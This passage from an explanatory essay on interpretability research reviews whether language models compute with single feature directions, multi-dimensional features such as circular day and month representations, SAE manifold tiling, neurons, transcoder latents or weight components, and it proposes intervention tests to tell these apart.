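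- **The groups are independent**, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are an approximate example, since knowing one usually says little about the other.
- **The values are a mixture of separate cases**, with b equal to zero in one of them. An example is a feature with a different axis for each breed of dog, where only one axis is nonzero at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does either. The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are a good candidate. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible days, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them independent.

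Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band across the plane. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%. Most other groups of latents had less mutual information and more points in the band, which makes them more reducible.

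Grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, then reconstructing activations using only the latents in one group, revealed circular representations of days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and of days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also suggested that these models use such representations to calculate with days and months.

The abstract of *Not All Language Model Features* calls the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That claim now looks too strong for Llama, since Feucht and colleagues found that a closely related version of the model converts months to numbers before adding. But the number circles they found also need two dimensions, so their result doesn't show that single directions are the unit.

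Irreducibility depends on the text as well as the model. If a dataset mentioned only towns around the coast of Iceland, their latitudes and longitudes would form a ring, and the pair would be irreducible. If it mentioned towns from all over the world, the pair would be much closer to reducible, even in the same model. Irreducibility alone therefore can't show that a model computes with several dimensions together.

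### Curved structures and local detectors

A circle is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth shape with fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sets of prompts that differed mainly in one concept, such as age, temperature or colour. The activations formed smooth shapes, with similar values close together. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" gradually changed the model's next-token probabilities.

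Such prompts make it easy to see a smooth shape, because little else varies between them. A curve is almost straight between neighbouring points, so a gradual change there is weak evidence that the model uses the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole shape. The same latents fire throughout, and their strengths show the position on the shape.
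- **Shattering.** Different latents cover different regions, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many redundant latents fire in overlapping regions, and no small group represents the whole shape.

Bhalla and colleagues call the last two tiling. They proved that capture is possible when k latents span the k dimensions containing the shape, the reconstruction is good, and no two latents in the dictionary have a cosine with an absolute value of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a shape in two dimensions, the limit is 1/3. A wide dictionary has difficulty meeting the cosine condition because feature splitting produces latents with similar directions. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder, which a trained SAE may not have.

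The days of the week show how the sparsity penalty can favour tiling. Suppose that they lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could use four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, because latents can't have negative values. The sum of the active latents, which the penalty is based on, would then be

|cos θ| + |sin θ|

for a day at angle θ, or about 1.27 on average over the seven days. If each day has its own latent instead, only one latent fires, with a value of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, but the one with seven latents has the lower penalty.

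A researcher looking at those seven latents one at a time would find specialised features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Each would look narrower than the variable they share, the day of the week, by the measures of breadth described earlier. An SAE might likewise split a general temperature variable into latents for freezing, mild and hot. The number of specialised latents would then reflect how finely the dictionary divides the variable, not how many separate features the model has.

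#### What happens in practice

On artificial data with 48 known shapes, the SAEs' results depended heavily on how many latents were allowed to fire. With very few, the SAEs shattered the shapes. They came closest to capture at around four latents and moved into dilution with more.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. They had therefore split one variable across several latents, each of which would suggest a different feature.

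To recover the shared variable, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents whose firing was related. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum over latents of hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between latents i and j. J should be positive between latents that capture a manifold together, because they fire together, and strongly negative between latents that shatter it, because one fires in place of the others. This method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

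In a small test with three latents from each of three manifolds, J separated the manifolds well, but the cosine between decoder directions did not. Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering those cosines, so their method may miss other manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues warn that their own method is unreliable when latents respond to several things. They suggest that tiling helps explain why dictionaries from different seeds disagree, since two runs can divide the same shape at different places, much as they can divide the same subspace into different directions.

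Goodfire has since studied vision models with a different method, which decomposes activations into subspaces from the start, and reports that most concepts in these models have several dimensions. This supports looking for units larger than single directions, though a method designed to find subspaces may also be more likely to describe a concept as multidimensional.

### Neurons as units

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron can respond to several subjects. Such a neuron can still be a useful unit of computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are", not "is".

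They measured a circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it with average activations. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the model's preference for the right verb. They measured completeness by replacing the circuit itself instead, and a score of 0 means the rest of the model has no such preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both, so it was about as sparse as a circuit of SAE latents.

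Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because of which activations they used and how they selected the circuit's components. Many used the MLP block's output, which mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also selected neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

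They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this prompt, their method found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. A single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in their dataset.

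The interventions are good evidence that these neurons matter, but the neat groups came from choosing 23 of the 257 by hand. Arora and colleagues accept that large neuron circuits are still too hard for people to interpret. A sparse circuit for each prompt doesn't mean the model has a small set of reusable units, and Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits varied a lot between examples of the same task. The agreement sentences followed fixed templates, which probably made it easier to find neurons that worked for all of them.

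#### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons are good units, a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP block might learn latents that match individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such latents in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They defined a neuron feature as a latent whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

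In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% of latents in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. But they fired much more often than other latents and accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations. They were much less common in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared, and a little under half were neuron features. Thirty times as many latents gave only about twice as many reproducible ones. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting the two signs separately, so neurons can explain much but not all of the agreement.

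Another test used the Jacobian, a matrix showing how small changes to each input of the block affect each output. A transcoder can produce similar outputs to the MLP block without responding to changes in the same way. The cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. A latent that copies a neuron has an advantage on this test, because the block's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. The other latents could still have combined to match it, but they mostly didn't. The score of 0.3 also shows that even the full transcoder poorly matched how the block responds to changes.

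Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open the possibility that transcoders also find other features. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the latent selected for a phrase fired on it in 75.6% of cases, whereas almost none of the selected neurons did. The word "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in Gemma, and transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. The authors are unsure whether the model itself uses these combinations.

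This case for neurons also has limits. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, but its weaker ones were more mixed. Starting the latents at neuron directions raised the share whose encoder resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, so the number of neuron features partly reflects how researchers train the transcoder. Neurons also belong to MLP blocks, so studying them doesn't explain how attention moves information between tokens.

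### Parts of the weights

Dictionary learning and the study of individual neurons both analyse a model's activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's weights into components that each perform a small part of the computation. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from 2025, the components must add up to the original weights. They should also be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any one input.

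This could solve the animal problem because different components can read overlapping directions. Suppose that the elephant circuit writes a vector u and the size circuit writes a vector w. With the two-dimensional example from earlier, the weight matrix is

W = u eᵀ + w sᵀ

so that its output for an activation x is

Wx = u(e·x) + w(s·x)

The two components show exactly what each circuit reads and writes, so we don't need to express the activation as a sum of size, furriness and elephant features.

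But the weights alone don't determine this division. Since e = 0.8s − 0.6f, the same matrix is also

W = (0.8u + w)sᵀ − 0.6u fᵀ

which has one component that reads size and another that reads furriness. Both versions are exact and both have two components. To choose between them, the method relies on how many components each input needs, and so on the data. A preference for few components could introduce biases of its own, as the sparsity penalty does in SAEs. Researchers would therefore need to run the same checks on weight components as on latents, including whether separate runs agree.

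### Tests that could distinguish the units

Each kind of unit predicts a different result when researchers intervene on a model:

| Proposed unit | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Single directions | Changing one value has the predicted effect in every circuit that uses the property, including with new combinations of other properties |
| Multi-dimensional features | Moving along the curve gives sensible intermediate behaviour, while moving the same distance off the curve disrupts it |
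| Neurons | A small set of neurons preserves the behaviour, and the same neurons work on examples that differ in wording and subject |
| Weight components | Removing one component removes one operation wherever the model uses it, and leaves other operations intact |

Passing one of these tests would not rule out the other units, because removing a neuron also removes the weights it reads and writes with, and a neuron's output always points along one direction. A useful comparison would therefore be one where the expected result depends on the unit. In the animal example, researchers could remove the elephant component while leaving the activation unchanged. If the model lost facts about elephants but could still judge their size, that would favour weight components over any single dictionary of activations.

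Another test would separate features of the model from patterns in the text. Researchers could mix real latents with artificial directions that have similar statistics, then try to tell them apart using only the model's weights. In small networks built to store features in superposition, the weights visibly line up with the features. If a language model's weights showed no difference between the real latents and the artificial directions, there would be little reason to think that the model computes with the latents.

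Tacit knowledge is the hardest possibility to test. If removing any small set of directions, neurons or components has little effect on a behaviour, the behaviour may be spread over the whole model, or the model may have backup copies of the same information. Researchers could distinguish these cases by removing the suspected copies together, but if that also has little effect, they may have chosen the wrong parts.
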